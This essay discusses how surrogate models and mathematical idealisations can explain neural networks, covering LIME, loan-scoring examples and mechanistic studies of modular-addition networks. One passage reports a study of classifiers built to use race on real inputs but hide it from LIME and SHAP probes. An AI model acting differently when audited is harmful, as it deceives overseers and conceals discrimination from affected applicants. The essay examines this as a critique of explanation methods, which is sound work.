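Suppose the bank's network gives an applicant a score of 56, and a loan requires 60. To keep the arithmetic short, the program in this example changes only two inputs and makes four copies.

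| | Income | Debts as a share of income | Network's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | $45,000 | 50% | 56 | 1 |
| Copy 1 | $50,000 | 50% | 60 | 0.5 |
| Copy 2 | $40,000 | 50% | 50 | 0.5 |
| Copy 3 | $45,000 | 40% | 58 | 0.5 |
| Copy 4 | $45,000 | 60% | 53 | 0.5 |

The copies lie symmetrically around the applicant, so the best fit is easy to find by hand. Between copies 2 and 1, income rises by $10,000 and the score by 10, which makes each extra $1,000 worth 1 point. Between copies 3 and 4, debts rise by 20 percentage points and the score falls by 5, so each percentage point costs 0.25. The constant is the weighted average of the five scores, 55.5:

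score ≈ 55.5 + 1 × (income − 45) − 0.25 × (debts − 50)

with income in thousands of dollars and debts in per cent. The formula is never more than half a point off for these five people and gives the right verdict on all of them. The bank could tell the applicant that another $5,000 a year would have been enough, and this would be true. But for someone with the same debts and an income of $150,000, the formula gives 160.5, on a scale that stops at 100.

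LIME can also avoid the loan tree's mistake. If some copies change home ownership but keep the same postcode, the score will hardly move, and the formula will give home ownership a weight close to zero. Whether that weight is right depends on whether "important" means that changing an input changes the score, or that the input helps predict the score. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes judging lists of important inputs by how well those inputs predict the network's outputs on realistic data. By that standard home ownership might rank quite high, because real applicants who own homes tend to live in postcodes that score well. An applicant thinking of buying a home needs the first sense of "important", while someone guessing next week's verdicts could use the second.

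LIME makes altered copies of an image by greying out patches. Fleisher describes a classifier that was good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME showed that it relied on the snow in the background, which was more common in the training pictures of wolves. The linear formula LIME used works nothing like the classifier and would be useless for most other pictures. Even so, a developer who sees the result learns something true about the classifier and can expect it to fail on a wolf standing in grass.

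### Useful falsehoods

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists learn from models with the same two faults. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of a gas to its amount n, where R is a constant. It treats the molecules as if they never interacted, which is false of every real gas. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours using a model of an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. Philosophers call such deliberate distortions *idealisations*, and most agree that idealised models can give understanding.

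Fleisher describes three benefits of idealisation that are also signs that a model is idealised rather than simply mistaken. An idealisation makes a model simple enough to grasp. It can show what makes no difference, as when the gas law sets the effect of molecular interactions to zero. It can also leave out things that do make a difference so that one pattern stands out, as when assuming an infinite population removes the effects of chance from the bat example. LIME's formulas have all three features: they are short, they give unimportant inputs a weight of zero, and they leave out large changes to an input to focus on the small ones that an applicant could realistically make.

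Fleisher admits that a bad model can be simple too, and treats the three signs as evidence only when the model also predicts well. He also concedes that LIME and its rivals often disagree about which inputs matter, and that good uses of them may be rare at present. He concludes only that a surrogate that works differently from a network could, in principle, help people understand it. That seems right, and the wolves are a good example. But the comparison with the gas law makes LIME look better than it is. Physicists know roughly when the law fails, for instance at high pressure, and why. The applicant can't tell from the linear formula that it fails at 160.5, or why.

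Elgin (2022) makes a stronger claim than Fleisher needs, arguing in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that scientists not only may but *ought* to leave certain things out of a model, because too much information hides patterns. For example, the full equations for water dripping from a tap are too hard to solve, but near the point where a drop breaks off, physicists can treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. This simplified model explains why different liquids have the same shape as they break. Elgin thinks that even someone who could solve the full equations for every drip might never notice this shared shape, because the solutions would all differ in detail.

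The gas law has more accurate successors. One of them, the *virial equation*, adds a series of corrections:

pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

Here N is the number of molecules, k is a constant, and B, C and D depend on the forces between the molecules. With enough terms the equation can be as precise as anyone likes, and if all the corrections are zero it becomes the ideal gas law again. Physicists still use the ideal gas law for thin gases. Its success there shows that the forces between molecules hardly matter under those conditions, which a long list of corrections would obscure.

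P could learn from a surrogate in the same way. Suppose a formula using only income and debts matched the bank's scores for renters under 30 to within a point. P would then know that the other 58 inputs make little difference to those applicants' scores, at least when those inputs vary as they usually do.

Elgin is writing about *effective* models, however, and says that the same inaccuracy can help with one question and mislead on another. An economist studying total car sales can treat buyers as perfectly rational, since their quirks cancel out, but a psychologist studying why teenage boys like flashy cars cannot. Physicists model the atomic nucleus both as a drop of liquid and as a rigid shell, depending on the problem. So Elgin's argument explains how a false model of a network could be worth having, but P can't use it to determine whether a particular surrogate is effective.

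### When the target is itself a model

Surrogates also differ from the gas law in what they represent. An ideal gas and a more realistic model of a gas both represent gases, but the loan tree represents a network, which is itself a model that the bank uses to judge applicants. Páez argues in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that surrogates therefore don't fit the usual categories of idealisation. The essay is about *toy surrogate models*, such as short rule lists and small decision trees, which are meant to show people without technical training how a whole system works.

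*Galilean* idealisations are temporary. Scientists simplify a problem that is too hard to compute, then put the details back when they can. Páez points out that nobody will ever do this with a toy surrogate, because restoring all the details would bring back the network that people couldn't understand. *Aristotelian* idealisations keep only the factors that make a difference to the outcome. Páez argues that toy surrogates don't fit this category either, because the methods for making them can produce many equally accurate models that use different inputs, and there is no known ground truth to decide between them.

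The first point is right, but it may matter less than it seems, since physicists also keep the ideal gas law even though they have the virial equation. The second goes too far, because there is a ground truth about which inputs the network responds to, and the analyst can find it by changing the inputs one at a time. It helps that the target is itself a model, because P can rerun N with one thing changed as often as necessary, which a biologist can't do with the evolution of bats.

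Páez concludes that a toy surrogate is valuable for what people can do with it. Understanding a system means being able to use it and to say correctly what it would do if things were different. A toy surrogate must therefore approximate the target's performance reasonably well, and user studies must show that people understand it. One of Páez's examples is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a *random forest* (a large collection of decision trees) that predicts the risk of diabetes. In their study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules.

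Both conditions are necessary, because a study like this one can show that people read the tree well, but not that the tree behaves like the forest. According to *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which deals with software for spotting fake reviews, designers who pursue one aim and neglect the other end up with either faithful explanations that nobody can use or "human-friendly stories that are weakly tethered to what the model ...". Páez's first condition is meant to rule out such stories, but "reasonably well" is vague. The loan tree's 93 per cent agreement sounds reasonable, but it did not prevent the mistake about home ownership.

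### Telling idealisation from deception

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, tries to say more exactly when a distortion is acceptable by contrasting the ideal gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later had to remove the simplification. Both models contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't explain what was wrong with the nitrogen model. The same cut-off might have been harmless in a study of gardens beside a motorway.

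Sullivan checks an explanation method in four stages, asking (1) what the explanation is for; (2) whether the kind of idealisation suits that purpose and whether its makers can justify it; (3) whether the method passes tests that reflect the aims of that kind of idealisation; and (4) whether the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. For the third stage, Sullivan takes up the idea that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference, and suggests three tests. In the table, b is the network and e is the surrogate.

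| Test | What it requires | The loan tree |
|---|---|---|
| Map | b(x) = e(x) for every input x | Fails for 7 applications in 100 |
| Elimination | Removing any inputs that e treats as irrelevant leaves the network's decision unchanged | Fails wherever the postcode decides the verdict |
| Probability | Another test holds with a probability above some threshold t | Passes the map test at t = 0.9 but not at 0.95 |

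The map test does not check reasons, so a surrogate could pass it even if it used race where the original uses age and criminal history. The elimination test does check reasons and is more useful for P. Sullivan knows of no experiment that carries it out. One difficulty is that a network needs a number for every input, so "removing" the postcode means replacing it with another value, perhaps an average or another applicant's postcode, and the result may depend on the choice.

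LIME does poorly on these tests. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best explanation method agreed with the original model only about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. In another study, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that used a sensitive feature such as race when classifying real people but ignored it on inputs that looked like LIME's artificial copies. LIME's explanations hid the feature that mattered most. The same trick worked on SHAP, a related method that uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Sullivan concludes that both methods risk failing as idealisations, and objects that Fleisher shows only that LIME is meant to idealise, without checking whether it succeeds.

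The fourth stage raises a problem for flagging. The gas law works as an idealisation partly because its users know that molecules do interact and that the interaction was set to zero to simplify. An applicant who sees a zero beside "postcode" will probably think postcode has no effect, which may be false. The bank could prevent this by stating the key along with the formula, such as "These weights hold for small changes to your own application".

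### High agreement on the wrong question

Two sets of experiments show in more detail how a close match can mislead. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained small networks to predict numbers such as medical insurance costs, and then fitted a linear surrogate g to each network f. The *linearity score* measures how much of the variation in the network's outputs the surrogate captures:

λ = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

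A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score of 0 means that g does no better than always guessing the network's average output. Eshbaugh measured how well each model predicted the true costs with the same kind of score, R², using those costs in place of the network's outputs.

| Insurance costs | Match with the network (λ) | Accuracy on real costs (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | | 0.87 |
| Linear formula fitted to the real costs | | 0.78 |
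| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate matched the network closely but predicted real costs worse than a linear formula unrelated to the network. Eshbaugh concludes that explaining a network's behaviour is different from explaining the structure in the data.

This is less damaging to P than it sounds, since a surrogate should copy the network's mistakes, like the equation that overrates tall basketball players. The missing 8 per cent is a more serious problem. The network predicts costs better than any linear formula, so a linear surrogate can't contain whatever gives the network that advantage, however high the surrogate's score. A score of 0.92 could be enough for someone who wants to know roughly how the network's predictions rise with age, but the surrogate can't explain why the network beats a simple formula.

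A single score can also hide differences between groups of inputs. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, leaving out the lowest and highest tenths of the data by income. The linearity score was about 0.65 within the training range and almost the same for high incomes, but only 0.29 for low ones. At high incomes the surrogate predicted the real prices better than the network did, but the nearly unchanged score did not reveal that the network was performing poorly there.

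### Outside the training range

The best scientific models often work far beyond the cases they were designed for. In *Learning from learning machines*, Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues (2021) contrast Newton's mechanics with the epicycles of earlier astronomers, who added circles to circles until the result fitted the observed paths of the planets. Both models are false, but Newton's laws held far outside their original domain, while the epicycles failed on new data unless astronomers added more. A surrogate fitted to a network's outputs is more like the epicycles, so it will probably become less accurate when the inputs change.

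In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) looked for this problem. They trained small *transformers*, the type of network behind most chatbots, on strings of 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". The networks seemed to solve the task in two steps that people can follow. The first layer computed each position's nesting depth, and the second used the depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

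The second step relies on *attention*. The network computes a list of 32 numbers for the current position, compares it with another such list for each earlier position, and takes most of its information from the positions that match best. Researchers often study attention by compressing these lists to the few dimensions in which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues built this simplification into working copies of the network and compared the copies with the original.

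A copy compressed to four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original network on patterns of opening and closing brackets from the training data. On new patterns, the original was almost perfect, but the copy often disagreed with it. A copy with eight dimensions failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original got right. The compressed lists seem to have kept coarse facts, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost finer ones that mattered only on the harder strings. A researcher who trusted the copies would have underestimated what the network could do.

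A different simplification, in which the copy took information only from the single best match, had the opposite effect. The copy was faithful to the original on new patterns as well as old ones. But on strings nested more deeply than any in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75 per cent of the time. A researcher relying on the copy would have expected the network to handle deep nesting better than it does.

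The team found similar gaps in somewhat larger networks that predict the next character of a computer program. The networks had learned from Java code, and the simplified copies matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for a part of one network that appears to copy earlier words. With that part simplified, the network agreed with the original on 75 per cent of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61 per cent in one of the other languages. However, more deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket.

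The researchers studied small networks and simplified one part at a time, so we don't know how large the gaps would be in larger systems. Fitting the simplified version to more varied data would probably help, but Friedman and colleagues doubt that it would always be enough, because a feature can strongly affect what a network does and still account for little of the variation in its activity. They compare this to research on the retina, which scientists tested for years with simple bars and grids. Those tests could not have revealed what some retinal cells do, because these cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

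### Harmless for which question, and where?

Whether a distortion does harm depends, then, on the question and on the inputs. Let q(N, x) be the true answer to a question about the network N at input x, and q(M, x) the answer that the surrogate M gives. The distortions in M are harmless for that question, over a range of inputs R, if

|q(N, x) − q(M, x)| ≤ ε for every x in R

where ε is the largest error that P can tolerate. The linear formula for the loan applicant passes at the five points in the table if the question is about scores and ε is half a point. It fails at $150,000. It says nothing at all about which hidden units the network uses, so it can't pass for that question anywhere.

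The folding network shows that an idealisation can be good for answering one question and bad for answering another, even when the inputs stay the same. Suppose that training had produced weights slightly different from the ideal ones, so that every layer's output was 1 per cent too small. "Fold ten times" would then be an idealisation. It would still be an excellent description of what each layer does and a good guide to the first few outputs. For the input 0.3, perfect folding gives 0.4 after three layers, and the network would give about 0.39. But each layer can roughly double the error it receives, so the idealisation would be unreliable for predicting the final output. After ten layers, perfect folding gives 0.8, while the network would give about 0.54.

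P can't test every input, and has to find R some other way. For a network built from on-off units, the inequalities that define an on-off pattern mark out a range over which a linear surrogate can be perfectly accurate, but that range may be tiny. In the ten-fold network with ideal weights, the range around 0.3 is a single row of the 1,024-row table, where the output changes 1,024 times as fast as x. If LIME took its copies from anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the rises and falls would almost cancel out, and its result would indicate that x hardly matters. That would be correct about the average trend between 0.2 and 0.4, but very wrong about what happens when x changes slightly.

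## Has a mathematical model ever made a trained network transparent?

"Fold ten times" is a short and exact model, but somebody chose that network's weights by hand. For trained networks, researchers have come closest with small ones that learned *modular addition*. This is how people add hours on a clock, where 10 plus 4 is 2 because the count starts again at 12. Several teams have analyzed such networks since 2023, often checking one another's models, and they still disagree about some of what happens inside.

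### Adding by turning

Each hour on a clock face takes up 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Adding the two angles gives 450 degrees, or a full turn plus 90 degrees, which is the position of 3. This is correct, since 7 + 8 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3.

A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. It can then add the angles A and B by multiplying those numbers:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

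sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 210 and 240 degrees, the first line gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network that adds on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. Given a and b, the network produces a score for each possible answer c, and the highest score wins. The scores nearly follow a formula:

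score(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Each k is a *frequency*, which can be pictured as a clock whose hand moves k places when 1 is added, and αₖ is that clock's weight in the total. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so all five cosines equal 1. If every αₖ were 1, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2. A single clock would be unreliable. For an answer off by 8, the cosine for k = 14 is 0.998, almost as high as for the right answer, but the other four frequencies bring the total down to 1.4.

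### How the formula came to light

The network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads (separate copies of the attention step) and 512 hidden units. It learned from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised these pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose steeply to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed jump, which researchers call *grokking*, suggested that the network had found a rule.

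Attention and activations rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed, which gave Nanda and colleagues a clue to the rule. They therefore applied a *Fourier transform*, a standard calculation that splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies. The network's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it stores for each input, contained only six strong frequencies out of a possible 56, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a single frequency. The formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores.

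The team also altered the network and measured its loss, because a good fit to the scores would not show that the network depends on these waves.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the scores with the fitted formula | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the cosines and sines of the five frequencies from the hidden units' activity | 5.27 |

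Without the five frequencies, the network does worse than if it gave all 113 answers the same score, which would produce a loss of 4.73. With only those frequencies, it does slightly better than the full network. The formula is therefore an idealisation that omits activity that made the network's answers slightly worse.

Nanda and colleagues also used the formula to study how the network learned. They measured its loss on the training pairs with the five frequencies removed. From about pass 1,400 this loss rose, which meant that the network was relying on those frequencies more and more. Accuracy on unseen pairs did not rise sharply until about pass 9,400, so the procedure had been forming for some 8,000 passes before it showed in the network's answers to new sums. This is a good example of surrogative reasoning about a network, because the formula revealed early progress that was not visible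 in the outputs or the raw weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. But the measure requires knowing the final frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues could not use it to predict when the jump in accuracy would come.

### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that some similar networks trained to add modulo 59 used a different procedure. The researchers called the procedure that multiplies cosines and sines the *Clock*. They called the other one the *Pizza* because it averages the points on the circle that represent the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle, where a pizza's toppings would be.

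On an ordinary clock, the midpoint between 7 and 8 is in the direction of 225 degrees. Doubling that gives 450, which is equivalent to 90 degrees, the position of 3 and the sum of 7 and 8 on a clock. The midpoint between 1 and 2 is on the opposite side, at 45 degrees, and doubling that also gives 90. All pairs that add up to 3 on the clock have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line, or which pair of pizza slices, the midpoint is in. Averaging needs no multiplication, and on-off units can then identify the line.

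The Pizza has a weakness. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza's scores contain an extra factor that shrinks to zero for such opposite pairs:

score(c) ≈ |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The networks overcome this by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. One Pizza network got all the sums right with six circles, but only 32.8 per cent when the researchers left it with a single circle.

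Zhong and colleagues could tell the procedures apart by the extra factor, which makes a Pizza network's scores depend on the distance between a and b. In the network with a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula 75 per cent. Networks with ordinary attention tended towards the Clock, networks with attention fixed at a constant value tended towards the Pizza, and some networks seemed to mix the two.

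Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that had perfectly learned the task arranged the numbers in clean circles. Among deeper networks the share was about 6 to 12 per cent. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in support of the circle as a robust regularity. Zhong and colleagues' strict threshold for a clean circle may explain part of the discrepancy.

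In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined a network of the Pizza type with all its circles in place. The Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent. This happened because most hidden units also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. The extra wave helps most when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza procedure is weakest, so it makes the scores look like a Clock's. Choosing between the procedures by how well they fitted the scores would therefore have given the wrong account of the network's steps.

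### One account for both?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one strategy. The strategy resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose an hour from 1 to 12 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 and remainder 0 when divided by 3. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 7 or 11 and the second to 3, 6, 9 or 12, so the hour must be 3.

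A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so according to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use an approximate version. A hidden unit switches on for a group of answers that are neighbours on its own clock, and the right answer gets the most support across the different frequencies. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed that pattern. When the modulus was 66, which has other factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact groups. Replacing hidden units with idealised waves did not reduce accuracy in networks of one to four layers, across a wide range of training settings.

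This account covers more networks than either of its rivals because it leaves out how each network combines a and b. That omission is reasonable for someone who wants to know what all these networks have in common, but it makes the account less useful to P, who has one network and wants to know whether it multiplies or averages.

Much the same team followed up with *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the hidden units by frequency, and looked at each group's weighted sums before the units switch on or off. In both networks, the sums formed the flat disc that averaging produces. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the team concludes that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". If that is right,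 Nanda and colleagues' formula still describes the scores well, but their account of where the multiplication happens needs correcting.

The fullest account so far concerns an even simpler design with no attention. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with 512 hidden units to add modulo 23. Each unit follows one frequency and in effect votes for an answer, though its vote contains a lot of noise. When the units cover every frequency and spread evenly around each circle, most of the noise cancels. For the inputs x and y, the score of answer j is then proportional to

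−1 + (23/2)·[j = x + y] + (23/4)·[j = 2x] + (23/4)·[j = 2y]

where a bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo 23, and 0 otherwise. For 7 and 8, the right answer, 15, gets 10.5. The answers 14 and 16 get 4.75 each, because the noise does not cancel completely at twice each input, and everything else gets −1. The derivation assumes units that square their sums instead of switching on and off. He and colleagues tested whether this matters by swapping the function inside trained networks. With squares or absolute values the networks still got every sum right, but with plain or cubed sums their accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, which is what guessing would give. So the exact on-off function, which one might have thought essential, makes little difference to the answers.

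He and colleagues also explain where the frequencies come from. Several waves compete in each unit during training, and the one that started out strongest and best aligned between the layers comes to dominate. However, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) treats the question of why training on sums produces waves at all as not fully answered, and looks for the answer in the statistics of the training data.

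### What the formula represents

The DEKI conditions (denotation, exemplification, a key and imputation) help to separate what these teams have settled from what they have not.

Nanda and colleagues' formula *denotes* one trained network when k is set to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, since another training run would probably produce other frequencies. If k is left open, the formula denotes a type of network. Claiming that it holds for the whole type is much riskier, because some networks lack clean circles.

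The formula *exemplifies* the fact that a and b affect the scores only through their sum. A reader can see at once that 7 + 8 and 5 + 10 must get the same scores. Nobody would notice this in a table of all the scores, which has about 1.4 million entries.

The *key* is mostly the Fourier transform, which translates an angle in the formula into a pattern of activity in the network. In this respect the formula does far better than the loan tree, because its key is explicit and mathematicians have used it for two centuries. The key also works in both directions, so a critic can find a frequency in the formula, delete it from the network and see what happens. The network's content was implicit, in Humphreys's sense, until researchers used the transform to show what the activations represented.

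As with the loan tree, though, what the formula *imputes* to the network depends on whether the key covers only the scores or also the steps. The removal tests strongly support the claim about scores, which is that they come from five waves that agree at the right answer. The claim about steps is that attention and the hidden units multiply cosines and sines. Nanda and colleagues found the products in the hidden units' activity, which shows that the network computes them, but not that it does so in the way the formula suggests. The later work on averaging gives a reason to doubt that it does.

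The formula also leaves out the 79 hidden units that do not closely follow one frequency, the remaining 5 per cent of the variation in the scores, and how on-off units can produce a product. Yip and colleagues worked on the last of these for Pizza networks. They found that the hidden units do something like estimating the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per unit. The exact area would be proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59), the wave needed for the scores.

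So the formula makes the network transparent to P for some purposes. P can say how the network picks an answer, predict which damage would ruin it, and follow its progress in training. This is more than any surrogate of the bank's network offered. But P could not use the formula alone to say what a given hidden unit does.

### Short proofs as a measure

Each of these teams thought it had good evidence, but later teams found structure that it had missed. A measure of how much of a network a model captures would help. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using the model to prove something about the network and seeing how short the proof is.

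For example, suppose someone wants a guarantee that the ten-fold network's output always lies between 0 and 1. Without a model, they would have to check all 1,024 pieces. With the model "fold ten times", they need to check only that a single fold never takes a number out of that range.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small networks trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copy the one they attend to most. The team wrote 102 kinds of proof that use this knowledge to varying degrees. Each proof gives a lower bound on accuracy.

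| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Computer operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every possible input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| The network's division into separate paths | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also how the network finds and copies the largest number | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The guarantee gets weaker because a proof must allow for the worst case in whatever the model leaves unexplained. It cannot rule out that small errors add up, even if they mostly cancel in the real network. Some of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of practically zero for networks that are almost always right. Gross and colleagues consider this unexplained noise the main obstacle, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why it cancels.

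*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a way to grade accuracy and simplicity together. This is a clear improvement on measuring discrepancy alone, because an exact duplicate of a network supports only the longest proof. But we still learn little about P from this measure. Nobody can follow two million operations, and Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs gave no new kind of insight into the networks.

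For modular addition, Yip and colleagues used their rectangles to prove upper bounds on the error of their account of the hidden units. For the four frequencies in their main network, they could guarantee that the error was no more than 48 to 70 per cent of the correct value. The actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. A bound below 100 per cent shows that the account has captured something, but the gap between the bound and the actual error shows how much of the units' accuracy the account does not explain. The account also did not suit every network, since only 100 of 151 had the same main frequency in the input and output of every unit.

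Proofs have also exposed gaps in related work. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) treated the trigonometric formula as a special case of a procedure for combining many kinds of operations, including ways of shuffling a list. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the experiment on shuffles of five and six objects and reached different conclusions. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both explanations had missed much of the internal structure, and combined them into a more complete one. The combined explanation yielded useful proofs for a large fraction of the networks, and testing it revealed that many of the others did not work as it said.

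### A network trained on atomic nuclei

Modular addition is a made-up task with a known answer. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) tried similar methods on real measurements of 3,363 atomic nuclei. Their networks take the number of protons (Z) and neutrons (N) in a nucleus and predict properties such as its *binding energy*, the energy needed to pull it apart.

The networks' embeddings have many dimensions, but a projection onto the three in which they vary most shows a helix, with the numbers of protons or neutrons in order along it. Such projections sometimes produce waves that are not in the data, so Kitouni and colleagues checked that a few of these dimensions were enough for most of the network's accuracy. They then fitted a mathematical helix to the embeddings and changed its shape to see how the predictions changed. Stretching the helix shifted the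 predicted energies by a constant amount, while widening it sharpened their downward curve.

Physicists can recognise both effects. A 1935 formula that treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid contains one term that grows with the total number of particles, Z + N, and another that lowers the energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ, in proportion to (N − Z)²/(Z + N). Kitouni and colleagues link the length of the helix to the first term and, more tentatively, its radius to the second. A network trained only on the formula's predictions developed a similar spiral.

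The helix makes part of this network visible, but it is a much weaker model than the trigonometric formula. The researchers fitted it to the stretch that looked most like a helix, and its links to the physics are resemblances between effects. It shows how the network arranges its inputs and roughly how that arrangement affects the output, but not the steps in between. The researchers could interpret it only because physicists already had the formula to compare it with.

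### Why these networks were tractable

The networks trained on modular addition had the same advantage to a greater degree. Mathematicians understood this operation long before anyone trained a network to do it, and the Fourier transform is the natural tool for anything that repeats around a circle. Once researchers saw the waves, they knew what to look for. When Zhong and colleagues found lines and unfamiliar curves, they had no comparable theory and made little progress.

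The task's small size also helped. A computer can run all 12,769 pairs in moments, so researchers could check a proposed formula on every input, whereas users of LIME have to find the range of inputs over which its formula can be trusted. And the network did only one thing. Its training included *weight decay*, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, which gradually removed what the network had memorised and left little but the general procedure. Without this or some similar pressure, Nanda and colleagues' networks never learned to solve sums they had not seen in training.

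Even so, the analysis took a great deal of work by hand, and some results on the task remain unexplained. Networks with a single hidden layer and fixed inputs use every available frequency, but networks that can learn their own embeddings or have more layers use only a handful. McCracken and colleagues found how to cause this change but could not explain why it happens.

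## If a model's structure matches the network's, is it the right model?

The teams that studied modular addition often judged a formula by how closely it fitted the network's numbers, and a close fit sometimes misled them about the network's steps. A stricter test is whether the model's parts are related to one another in the same way as the network's parts. *Structuralist* philosophers of science hold that a model represents its target because the two have the same structure.

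### Same structure

A structure, as structuralists use the word, is a set U of objects together with a set R of relations between them. Nguyen and Frigg stress how little this includes. The objects are mere placeholders, and a relation is just a list of the objects it links. If Ann manages Ben and Ben manages Cleo, then the relation "directly manages" is a list of two pairs:

U = {Ann, Ben, Cleo}, directly manages = {(Ann, Ben), (Ben, Cleo)}

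Three towns along a river, related by "is the next town upstream of", have the same structure as Ann, Ben and Cleo. If we pair Ann with the highest town, Ben with the middle one and Cleo with the lowest, the relation between towns holds for two of them exactly when the other relation holds for their partners. Such a one-to-one pairing is an *isomorphism*. Some structuralists prefer looser mappings, such as *homomorphisms*, which let several objects share a partner.

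The account explains surrogative reasoning, because the mapping turns each fact about the model's structure into a claim about the target. If mathematics is the study of structures, as some philosophers hold, the account also explains why mathematics is so useful in science.

As a definition of representation, though, isomorphism has much the same faults as similarity. A pendulum, for example, has the same mathematical structure as a certain electric circuit, but a model of one isn't automatically a model of the other. Later structuralists therefore follow Giere in adding a user, who in their version claims that the model and target are isomorphic.

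Matching structure, like similarity, can still serve as a standard of accuracy. But it is too strict for many good models, because idealisations are deliberate distortions of their targets, and it can also be far too lenient.

### Newman's objection

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that we would then know almost nothing about it.

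We can give a spoon, a shoe and a lamp the structure of the three river towns by defining a relation that holds between the spoon and the shoe, between the shoe and the lamp, and between nothing else. Because a relation is just a list of pairs, this one is as good as any other. The same method works for any three objects and, given enough objects, for any structure, so a claim that some objects have a certain structure can be wrong only about the number of objects.

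The claim becomes informative once we specify the relation. If the relation has to be "is heavier than", the claim is false, because a spoon doesn't outweigh a shoe. *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* (2019) defends structuralism in roughly this way, by reviving Rudolf Carnap's idea that the relations should be "founded", meaning real physical relations that people can experience.

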